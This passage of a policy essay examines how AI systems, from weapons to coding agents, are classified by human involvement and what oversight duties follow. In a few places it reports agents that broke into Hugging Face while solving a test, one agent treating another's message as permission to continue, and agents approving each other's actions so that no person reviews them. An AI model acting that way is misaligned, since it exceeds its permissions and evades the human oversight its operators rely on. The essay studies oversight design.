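The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, also sorts systems by human involvement. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon selects the target or group of targets, although a homing missile may find and follow its target on its own after launch. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can halt an attack before it causes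 unacceptable damage. In the grid's terms, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon is in the loop for the choice of target, and the operator of a supervised one is on the loop.

Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice unless the directive exempts them. Before formal development begins, senior officials check that the design would let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. They also check that the weapon would break off an attack or seek instructions if it couldn't finish within the set time and area. Before the armed forces field the weapon, officials look for test results showing that it works under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that tries to interfere with it. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

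The early review lets officials reject a weapon on principle before anyone has spent years building it. California lacks this safeguard, since the DMV first sees a car when its maker wants to use public roads. But the weapons reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon, and it doesn't have to publish their conclusions. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

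Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some supervised ones, such as systems that defend a ship or a base against a sudden missile attack. A sailor may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so requiring approval for each shot could result in the loss of the ship. A missile is also easier to identify than a person in a city street. The exemption is therefore defensible for this task, but more because the task is narrow than because a person supervises it, since the supervisor has little time to overrule the machine.

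No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts or bans weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The United States has generally preferred non-binding measures, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

### Which actions should an agent ask about?

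A self-driving car does one job on a finite network of roads, but a commercial AI agent may answer a customer, change a database and pay a supplier in the same hour. The agent's domain therefore consists mainly of its access rights. For example, whatever an agent decides, it can't make a bad payment if it has no access to the payment system.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, builds on this idea. The framework is voluntary guidance. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before they deploy it, to give it an identity so that they can trace its actions, and to release it gradually while they monitor it. People should approve actions at defined checkpoints, and the framework suggests where these belong:

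- high-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive data or making a final decision about someone's healthcare;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently or making a payment;
- unusual behaviour, such as reaching for a database that has nothing to do with the task.

The guidance thus recommends combining classes from the grid in one product, with a human in the loop for a few actions and on the loop for the rest. It also warns that reviewers may approve actions too readily, and says organisations should check whether their oversight works.

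A list of sensitive actions that need approval is better at catching single mistakes than small ones that add up. For example, a company might let an office agent reorder supplies for up to €200 an order from approved suppliers, and require approval for larger orders and new suppliers. A faulty stock count could lead the agent to place 300 small orders overnight without needing approval for any of them, at a cost of up to €60,000. The company therefore also needs a daily spending limit, and someone who can cancel the agent's payment card.

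The EU and the United States offer less specific official guidance. The EU's AI Act has no separate class for agents, so it requires human oversight of an agent that screens job applicants, because hiring is a high-risk use, but not of one that orders paper. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards, began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Its announced aims cover security, identity and compatibility between agents, and the initiative did not initially include a list of actions that need approval.

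Liability for an AI system's mistakes can be clear. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800, including interest and fees, because its website chatbot had misinformed the passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But a chatbot that only answers questions is a simple case. If an agent built by one company, running on another's model, places a bad order through a third company's shop, a customer may have to sue before finding out who is responsible. California avoids some of this uncertainty by requiring the permit holder to show that it can pay a judgment of up to $5 million.

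### A diagnosis without a doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

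*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. People with no earlier experience of eye imaging took the photographs. An independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's results. Among the 819 participants whose results the researchers could fully compare, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both figures exceeded the targets set before the trial, 85% and 82.5%.

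If 240 of 1,000 patients had the disease, close to the share in the trial, the software would refer about 209 of them, miss 31, and send about 71 people without it to a specialist. Whether that is good enough depends on what care patients would get otherwise. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, so a test during a routine appointment can find disease in patients whom no specialist would have seen. The trial did not measure this benefit or show that fewer people went blind.

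The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it specifies the camera. It excludes pregnant patients because retinopathy can progress quickly during pregnancy. The manufacturer carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the device's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended. Patients can then claim against the manufacturer, and the clinic's doctor doesn't have to take responsibility for a diagnosis the device made.

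Medical AI is harder to monitor than a robotaxi because people nearby can see a robotaxi in a construction zone, while a patient who gets a false all-clear usually doesn't know about the error. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, argue that incident reports are a poor way to detect gradual decline in medical AI, because a system can appear to work normally while changes in patients or data make it less accurate. They call for minimum standards for detecting and responding to this drift. One simple detection method would be for clinics to send a random sample of cleared images to specialists each month. With the figures above, about 4% of cleared patients would have the disease, so a clear rise in that share would be a reason to pause the device.

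### Should a safer system face stricter rules?

Yang and colleagues hold that oversight should increase with a system's autonomy and the clinical consequences of its actions. Many regulators agree about autonomy. But if an autonomous system already does better than people, strict rules may keep the public from using the safer option.

Driverless cars provide the best data on this question. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars up to January 2025 with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. If these figures are even roughly right, every month of needless delay leads to avoidable hospital admissions. Kalra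 and Groves (2017) made the general case against delay in *The Enemy of Good*, a study by the research organisation RAND. In most of the futures they modelled, allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

The crash data have limits, however. Waymo's own researchers did the comparison, although other scientists reviewed it for a journal. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so the researchers had to adjust the benchmark. The miles came from ordinary streets, and Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so the results don't show whether the cars are safe on freeways, where the DMV has now barred them. They also cover only one company, and a competitor with worse software shouldn't benefit from Waymo's record.

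Deaths are too rare for these data to measure well. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the average human record would average about 0.7 in 56.7 million miles and have an even chance of none. Kalra and Paddock (2016), also at RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was safer than people. If people cause *r* deaths per mile, a fleet that is no better has a probability of about e^(−*rn*) of driving *n* miles without one. This probability falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*, which is 275 million miles at the rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

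An average can also hide errors that many cars share. Human drivers mostly make separate mistakes, but thousands of cars running the same software can make the same mistake on the same day. The three Waymo cars that entered one closure are a small example. A software update can suddenly introduce such a fault in a fleet with an excellent record. This is a good reason to monitor even a system that outperforms people, and to keep the power to restrict it.

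It is a poor reason to require a person's approval. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people who oversee an AI that outperforms them tend to make the combined result worse, and no passenger could approve each turn of a steering wheel in time. Much of the disagreement fades once regulators decide separately how strict each requirement should be. Good evidence should shorten the release process and widen the permitted domain. It shouldn't end incident reports or remove the means to stop the system, because these place little burden on a safe company and the public needs them most when the evidence turns out to be wrong.

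If these duties apply only above a threshold of autonomy, they can encourage companies to sell systems that fall below it, even when those systems are more dangerous. A carmaker that sells a Level 2 system avoids California's three permits by leaving the driver responsible for watching the road. If drivers watch badly, as people who supervise reliable machines often do, that car could be more dangerous than a Level 4 car that has gone through every stage. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring comparable crash and failure reports for both kinds of car, without making every car with driver assistance drive 50,000 test miles first.

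## Can people place systems in these classes reliably?

Rules that treat each class differently work only if different people place the same system in the same class. If two inspectors disagree about whether a product is autonomous, its maker can't know which duties apply and has a reason to argue for the lighter ones. Researchers have tested how well people apply similar labels, but not the full grid of setting and human involvement.

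### An experiment with 361 people

The most direct test comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET recruited 361 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks (Aiken, 2021, *Classifying AI Systems*). Most read short descriptions of three to five systems and labelled each one, which produced 1,831 classifications. The systems included the Aegis missile defence system, a credit-scoring tool, a program that finds icebergs in satellite images, and AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go.

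Each participant used one of four frameworks. Three covered only a system's autonomy and its impact, meaning the harm it could do. The fourth, an early version of the OECD framework, covered nine characteristics, including those two. Aiken counted a label as consistent if at least 65% of participants chose it, and as accurate if at least 65% chose the same label as a panel of experts.

Participants classified systems by impact much better than by autonomy. With the best two-question framework, five of eight systems got a consistent and accurate label for impact, but only two did for autonomy. No framework did better on autonomy, and with the OECD version, no system got an accurate autonomy label.

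Individual participants who used the best two-question framework got 73% of the impact labels and 48% of the autonomy labels right. Someone guessing at random among the three autonomy labels would have been right about a third of the time. If errors on the two questions were independent, a participant would have got both labels right for about 35% of systems.

Aiken also measured how often pairs of participants agreed. Agreement ranged from 94% on the impact of Aegis to 28% on the autonomy of two other systems, a search-and-rescue detector and a tool that rates the quality of face images. The 28% came from a framework with four autonomy levels, so random choices would have produced 25% agreement.

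### Why "action" worked better than "high"

Three of the four frameworks, including the OECD version, graded autonomy by amount, with labels such as "high, medium, low" or "significant, some, minimal". The best two-question framework instead described what the system does before a person takes over.

| Label | What the system does | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Processes input, makes a decision and carries it out | Autonomous |
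| Decision | Makes a prediction or recommendation, but a person must act on it | Human in the loop |
| Perception | Flags information for a person to evaluate, decide on and act on | Human in the loop |

Choosing between "high" and "medium" requires some idea of how much autonomy AI systems usually have, and participants may differ on this. They can choose between "action" and "decision" just by knowing who takes the last step, which they can learn from a description.

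The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of descriptive labels well. The two-question framework with "high, medium, low" labels also had a longer definition of autonomy and a fourth label, "none", and CSET tested it in an earlier round with partly different systems. The "significant, some, minimal" framework is a fairer comparison because, like the framework with descriptive labels, it had three labels and a short definition, and its users were individually about as accurate. OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems* accordingly mentions only "some evidence" that descriptive labels help. In the earlier round, CSET also gave some people a one-page summary of the framework, and they did significantly better than those without it.

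Even with descriptive labels, people can disagree about which action the label refers to. The iceberg program automatically enters what it finds in a marine safety database, which officials use to evaluate shipping routes. The program acts alone if the action is updating the database, but it only informs people if the action is moving a shipping route.

### What the experiment can't settle

The participants were members of the public who spent about 11 minutes on the whole survey. Professionals might do better, but 11 US government staff who took the survey also labelled impact more consistently (57% of the time) than autonomy (29%). That group is too small to show much more.

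The expert answers were also uncertain, because experts sometimes disagreed and the researchers had to settle on one answer without complete knowledge of the system. Aiken therefore treats accuracy as a weaker measure than consistency. The descriptions also omitted important facts. The one for the face-image tool did not specify where it was used, and 64% of participants rated the tool a fundamental risk to human rights, although developers used its scores only to judge how reliable an image was.

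The grid may be easier to apply than these frameworks because it draws only one line on human involvement, where they draw two or three. With the OECD version, 76% of participants gave a program that predicts drug interactions "medium" autonomy, while the experts chose "low". Scientists evaluate the program's output before anyone relies on it, so both groups could have agreed that a human is in the loop. But no one has tested the grid itself, so this is a guess. The experiment also didn't ask participants to distinguish research from applied use, so it gives no evidence about whether people can do that reliably.

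Finally, the systems of 2020 each did one job in a fixed way, so a description of a credit-scoring tool can specify who makes the final decision. An AI agent, however, may ask for approval before one step but not the next.

### Later tests with more information

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), three researchers scored ten applications from their source code rather than from descriptions. The applications were built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for AI agents. The researchers' overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64, where 0 means raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. If the three possible scores were equally common, a kappa of 0.64 would mean that two raters agreed about 76% of the time.

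Agreement on human involvement was about as good, at 0.65, because AutoGen has a setting for it with three values. An agent can consult a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the score for never consulting the user. Agreement on what actions an agent could take was poor, at 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools, which a reviewer may struggle to trace.

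Even a clear setting such as "always ask" can mislead, because a developer can combine it with an automatic reply that lets the agent carry on after a delay if nobody answers. The user then has only a limited time to object, which puts them on the loop. The study was small and covered a single toolkit, but it suggests that trained raters with access to the code can place agents much more reliably than lay people with a paragraph of text.

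Written decision rules may also help. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI involved in their work. They used explicit rules to sort 1,535 answers into five levels, including one for AI that needs approval and a higher one for AI that acts unless the developer vetoes it. The boundary between those two levels is also the grid's line between human in the loop and autonomous operation. The researchers placed an answer between the two levels if it described AI taking action but mentioned neither approval nor a veto. However, the answers described what developers wanted, and a sentence about a preference is easier to classify than a product with dozens of settings.

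People also have trouble applying legal categories. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched 11 employees of a large industrial company classify their own AI projects under the EU's AI Act with an online questionnaire, then had another 67 use it alone. Participants struggled with terms such as "safety component", and some considered possible misuse when the question was about intended use. They were less confident about systems with many functions or unfinished features. Definitions and worked examples were the most popular aids, but 21 of the 67 still reported difficulty with particular questions. The study didn't measure how many classifications were right.

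Software also has trouble classifying some systems. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports that an automated classifier did well on prohibited and high-risk uses, which the EU AI Act describes explicitly, but had difficulty separating the two lower risk levels, which the Act defines less clearly.

### One product, different users

Better instructions can't make a label reliable if the level of human involvement it describes keeps changing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions.

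Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In the grid's terms, many users moved from in the loop to on the loop while using the same product. Some may just have changed a default that never suited them. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

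The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was gradual, with no jump when new models came out, so testing the model alone would probably not have revealed it.

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have some kind of human in the loop. The figure was 87% for simple tasks and 67% for complex ones, so people were less often involved in the work that is hardest to check. These percentages are upper limits on the involvement Anthropic could see, because Claude made the classifications and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It was nearly always right when it reported no involvement. People may also have reviewed some actions later, without Anthropic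 being able to see it.

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans ran by default in "auto mode", in which software checks each action and blocks risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users who had never changed their settings moved from in-the-loop to autonomous operation without choosing to. Enterprise customers at first had to opt in, so the default depended on the customer's plan.

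Many Claude Code users had already loosened the old controls by June 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the requests or told the agent to stop asking about certain commands. A classification based on the default setting would therefore have been wrong for much of the tool's use.

Changing a system's class doesn't necessarily make it less safe. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on code they cared about. Moving a product out of the human-in-the-loop class still matters to a regulator, even when it is an improvement, because it changes who is responsible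 for catching errors.

### Parts in different classes

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and often had to give one product a range of autonomy levels. The levels correspond to the five user roles described earlier, from operator (level 1) to observer (level 5). In some chat products, ordinary conversation was at level 1 while a research mode reached levels 3 to 5. On business platforms, an employee might design an agent step by step, at level 1 or 2, and then leave it to run whenever an email arrived, at up to level 5.

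Reviewers questioned only 37 of the index's 1,350 entries, but this is limited evidence of agreement because they were checking a colleague's work rather than starting afresh, and many entries recorded simple facts such as a release date. The index also relied on public information and demonstrations, and no information was found for 227 entries.

Two of the applications that Cihon and colleagues examined each had one agent that needed a person's input, while the agents that did the work ran without any. An inspector who checked only whether a human was in the loop would find one and might miss everything the other agents did.

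Agents can also approve each other's actions. Suppose a travel company's booking agent needs approval to spend more than €500, and the company has a second agent approve these bookings. The log will contain an approval for every large booking, but no person has to act, so the bookings are autonomous. The second agent may be a useful safeguard, as Claude Code's automated check seems to be, but it can also fail in the same way as the first, especially if both run on the same model. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent treated another's message as permission to continue an attack.

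A system can even change class within a single session. If Claude Code's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The user is then in the loop only for the later part of the work.

It may be impossible to tell afterwards when such changes happened. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear exactly when the harmful algorithmic parts entered the process, so nobody can say which decisions people made without the algorithm's influence.

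### Uber's drivers and Tesla's drivers

Companies have a financial interest in how their systems are classified. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a state test permit. California defined autonomous vehicles as those that could drive without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California* reports that Uber argued its cars did not need a permit because human drivers partly operated them. According to *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles* (Reed, 2016), Uber also said that the rules were meant for fully autonomous vehicles.

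California's DMV disagreed and told Uber to stop on the day the service began. Uber publicly refused two days later (Fortune, *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat*, 2016). On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles (Thanawala, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*, 2016). Uber withdrew the cars and obtained a permit the following March.

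The permit cost only $150, according to *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. The duties that came with it mattered more, especially having to report crashes and driver takeovers. Such reports would have been useful from the first day, when a camera filmed one of Uber's cars running a red light. Uber blamed the driver, but The New York Times later reported, citing internal documents, that the car had been driving itself.

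Tesla made a similar argument with more success. In late 2020 it told the DMV that the city-driving feature in its "Full Self-Driving" package was Level 2 driver assistance, because the driver had to watch the road and correct the car. The DMV accepted this, so Tesla could give the software to customers without a test or deployment permit. Tesla therefore did not have to submit the safety evidence and failure reports that the permits require, for software that eventually reached hundreds of thousands of cars. Since 2021, however, a federal order has required Tesla to report certain crashes involving driver assistance.

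In January 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering its view after software updates and videos of dangerous driving. But the case it brought that July was about advertising, and accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive, and in February 2026 it decided not to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars because the company had changed its marketing. That decision settled what Tesla could call the software in its advertising, but did not place the software under the permit rules.

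Uber and Tesla both required a human to monitor the car. The DMV distinguished their systems by what each was designed to do, which is hard for an outsider to verify, especially when a company says it is working towards driverless cars. The grid would class both as autonomous with a human on the loop. This settles whether a car with a watching driver is autonomous, but it puts ordinary lane-keeping in the same class. Regulators would still have to decide which on-the-loop cars need a permit.

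### How to make placement more reliable

The evidence supports classifying each type of action in each deployment, rather than the whole product. Anthropic similarly describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product's design. Whoever does the classifying can list the actions that affect anyone, ask whether each would go ahead if nobody responded, and check the answers against the logs.

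Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer service. The table shows how one month's records might look.

| Action | What the settings require | What the log shows | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to complaints | An employee sends each reply | Employees sent all 3,000 | Applied, human in the loop |
| Refunds up to €50 | No approval | 2,100 refunds | Applied, autonomous |
| Refunds over €50 | Approval | Employees approved 310 and another agent approved 90 | Applied: 310 with a human in the loop, 90 autonomous |
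| Predicting fraud with a new model | Hidden from staff | Nobody saw or used the predictions | Research, human in the loop |

Someone who checked only the settings would have put all the larger refunds in the human-in-the-loop class. To find the 90 exceptions, they would need the log to record whether a person or a program approved each refund. The log should also record when each request arrived, when it was approved and which software version was running. Even a detailed log can establish only a refund's class and not the quality of the review, because a recorded approval is not evidence that the employee read the request first.

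The organisation that uses the agent is usually best placed to keep these records. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably link separate requests from its business customers into complete sessions, and it can't see what those customers' staff do with the results. But organisations need products that make logging possible. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents they examined offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. Detailed logs can also expose customers' data and let managers track their staff, so organisations should restrict who can see them and delete them after a set time.

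A classification also needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it sooner. Canada's directive already makes departments update their assessments when a system's functions or scope change. For agents, the list could include:

- a change to an approval setting or a default, even if the supplier made it;
- access to a new tool or type of data, or a higher spending limit;
- a new model or a major software update;
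- a new purpose or group of users, including the first use outside a study;
- logs showing that people approve a much smaller share of actions than before.

If every small update required a full reassessment, companies would spend a lot of time on paperwork or stop making useful updates. In most cases, a short check of which actions now need a person's approval would be enough. A full review would be needed only if an action had changed class or could do more harm than before. In the shop, raising the automatic refund limit from €50 to €60 might need only a note, while raising it to €5,000 should trigger a review.

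Makers need a more stable classification than their customers do, because they can't redesign a product each time a customer changes a setting. Regulators could base a maker's duties on the product's most autonomous mode, and customers' duties on the settings they choose. A maker would then have to test automatic approval even if few customers used it, while a customer who kept manual approval would not need the monitoring that automatic approval requires. This would create some unnecessary work for makers whose most autonomous mode is rarely used, but they could avoid it by removing that mode.

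## Should governance sort AI systems in some other way?

Regulators can sort AI systems by something other than setting and human involvement, such as the harm a system's use could do, its model's capabilities, a limit on autonomy certified by an outside body, or measurements that change over time. Some researchers would also rule out one class of agent entirely.

### Start with the harm

*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* sums up the principle behind the EU's AI Act as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". According to *Risk levels*, a guide to the Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The guide lists computer games among the many uses of AI that face few rules or none.

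A program that plays the board game Go against people online makes every move without approval, so the grid puts it in the same class as a driverless taxi, but its mistakes only affect the outcome of a game. A tool that tells a judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend leaves the decision to the judge, yet a wrong score can add years to a sentence. A regulator who looked only at human involvement would supervise the Go program more closely than the sentencing tool. Impact also seems easier to assess than autonomy, since participants in CSET's experiment labelled it more consistently.

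Sorting AI systems by impact can make their setting and level of human involvement irrelevant to their class. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a listed use stays in the same class even if a judge has the final say. According to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, systems that monitor study participants through biometric signals wouldn't get special treatment for being in a research phase either.

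The resulting distinctions can look odd. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft excludes tools used by lawyers from the justice category because lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority. The same risk score could therefore count as high-risk when a judge consults it but not when a defence lawyer does. But only the judge can impose a sentence, and a supplier can find out which rule applies before selling the tool. The Act also provides for a yearly review of its list of high-risk uses and lets the Commission add or remove uses.

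General-purpose products are harder to classify. The European Commission's draft would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An office assistant advertised for any task could be high-risk because an employer might screen job applicants with it, even if most customers only schedule meetings. The provider can avoid this by limiting the product's stated purpose in all its materials, but a disclaimer in the terms of service won't help if the marketing promotes the excluded use. If the provider has properly excluded hiring, a customer who uses the assistant for it anyway can take on the provider's duties.

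A more serious weakness is that a system may do things unrelated to its purpose. OpenAI gave the agents that broke into Hugging Face a test to solve, and nobody would have put solving a test on a list of dangerous uses.

### Start with what the model can do

Rules based on capability apply to a model whatever its developer intends it for. They also allow for the possibility that someone will make the model autonomous after release. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of legal definitions of AI agents, describes how a programmer can do this by wrapping the model in a loop that reads its output as an instruction to other software, carries it out, returns the result to the model and repeats until the task is finished. Even if a supplier's own product requires approval at each step, a customer with direct access to the model can write a loop that runs without approval.

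In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that surpasses people, Aguirre (2025) suspects that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) argues that listing particular applications makes little sense for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, because such a system could have almost any application. It suggests that lawmakers may do better to define the capabilities that could lead to AGI.

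Lawmakers often use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a proxy for capability. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). A company can estimate this number before it starts training, and the number doesn't depend on whether the company plans to release the model. In these respects, compute thresholds give companies as much certainty as any fixed class.

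Compute thresholds are less reliable for tracking danger. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, used about 1/100,000 as much compute as GPT-4, although it far outperforms people at its one task. Algorithms also improve, and in image recognition the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models followed the same trend, a model that now needs 10²⁷ operations would need only about 10²⁵ in five years. Aguirre, who wants a legal cap on compute, accepts that in that case the cap would not stay useful for long.

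Developers can also test directly for dangerous capabilities. Feng and colleagues point out that in 2025 the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds partly by whether a model could complete certain long tasks autonomously. They object to scoring such tests as a simple pass or fail. Suppose one agent can earn money online by itself, while another can do so only if its user clicks "approve". A pass-or-fail test would rank the first as more dangerous, although in practice the two pose similar risks. Testers should therefore also record how a model performs with a little help.

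Even a perfect capability test would miss the sentencing aid. Such a tool can be a questionnaire and a formula that runs on an old laptop, and it does harm because a court relies on it. Capability thresholds can therefore supplement a list of dangerous uses but can't replace it.

### Certify a limit on autonomy

A capable agent can operate with little autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover an agent with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

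To get a certificate, the developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is modelled on a safety case but argues that the agent will behave at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer then runs its own private tests. If the agent behaves as the developer claims, the issuer grants the certificate. Otherwise, it asks for a new version of the agent or the case. The level also helps evaluators decide which other risks to examine. They might concentrate on whether an agent that is supposed to consult its user asks at the right moments, or on the long-term planning of a more independent agent.

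The developer would store the certificate with the agent's other data, where other developers and agents could read it. This would help a company that combines agents from several suppliers. In a team of only level 1 agents, each would wait for someone to give it work, while a team of level 5 agents might be hard to steer or audit.

A change to the agent's specifications or environment can void the certificate. For example, the developer might add a tool that edits a database or move the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then have to apply again, although the issuer could approve minor changes quickly.

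Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that rules for fully autonomous physical systems tend to rely on testing and certification before use. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, provides for what is in effect a driving test for the vehicle. But these rules are specific to one activity, whereas companies can adapt an AI agent to many. Nobody can write an equivalent test for an agent that does whatever an office needs, because its tasks can't be roughly predicted the way road conditions can.

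The tests are also immature. Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs rather than how much it involves its user. Frequent updates would add to the work of certification, and a new default setting, like the one Anthropic gave Claude Code, could immediately make a certificate misleading.

A regulator would also need the certificate to specify that the user is a person and not another agent. Even then, a level doesn't show how much damage the agent could do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, treats the five levels as part of a wider risk assessment and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. That seems better than basing a company's duties on the levels alone.

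### Measure continuously

Certificates and compute thresholds still put systems into classes with fixed boundaries. In *Towards Adaptive Categories*, Zeynep Engin and David Hand propose "dimensional governance", in which organisations keep measuring a system on three dimensions.

| Dimension | What it describes | What an organisation could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision authority | Who really makes the decisions | Who has final approval and who can override |
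| Process autonomy | How far the system runs without people | The share of decisions made without approval, and the range of actions the system can take alone |
| Accountability | Who answers for the results | Whether people can trace decisions, get explanations and have mistakes put right |

Engin and Hand would keep classes. Doctors calculate body mass index from height and weight, then use cut-offs of 25 and 30 to classify people as overweight or obese. Lenders score borrowers on a continuous scale and move the cut-off for a loan when the economy changes. Regulators could similarly keep the three dimensions, publish thresholds on them and adjust these as evidence accumulates.

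An organisation would take on a duty each time a system crossed a threshold. Once people can no longer check every output, the organisation would have to audit samples and improve how it handles exceptions. Once nobody can usefully follow how a system works, the organisation would have to validate the results instead. A system that moves from giving information to making decisions would need stronger ways for people to override it and formal rules on accountability. If several systems start to behave as a group, someone would have to monitor the whole network.

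Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic tool as an adviser. Doctors override 12% of its recommendations in the first year and 2% in the third. A doctor still signs every diagnosis, so the grid keeps the tool in the same class throughout. If the regulator treated any tool with an override rate below 5% as a decision-maker, the hospital would have to reclassify it. Measuring override rates can therefore reveal a slide towards rubber-stamping that the grid would miss. But a low rate can have several causes, as it did in Poland's job centres, so the hospital would need further evidence to know what had changed.

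A strong objection from those who prefer fixed classes is that a company needs to know its duties when it designs or buys a system, and a court has to decide whether the company broke a rule that existed at the time. Engin and Hand answer that companies would know the dimensions, the current thresholds and the process for changing them. This would help a company prepare for new rules, but the company couldn't predict whether its own staff's habits would take it over a threshold next year. Engin and Hand also warn against thresholds that move too often, and acknowledge that researchers haven't yet developed validated measures of the three dimensions.

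Monitoring can also create a perverse incentive. Reed and colleagues point out that detailed monitoring produces evidence a regulator can use against a company, while a company that monitors little can plead ignorance. A hospital that carefully tracked its override rate might face duties that a careless hospital would avoid. Regulators would therefore have to require these measurements.

Like Baum and Laux, *Mind The Gap* objects to treating autonomy as a matter of degree, because a human confirmation step is either there or not. This objection holds for a single action, but not for a system that takes thousands. In the online shop described earlier, employees approved 310 of 400 large refunds, or about 78%. A regulator could classify each refund with a yes-or-no test and still set a threshold for the overall share that employees approve.

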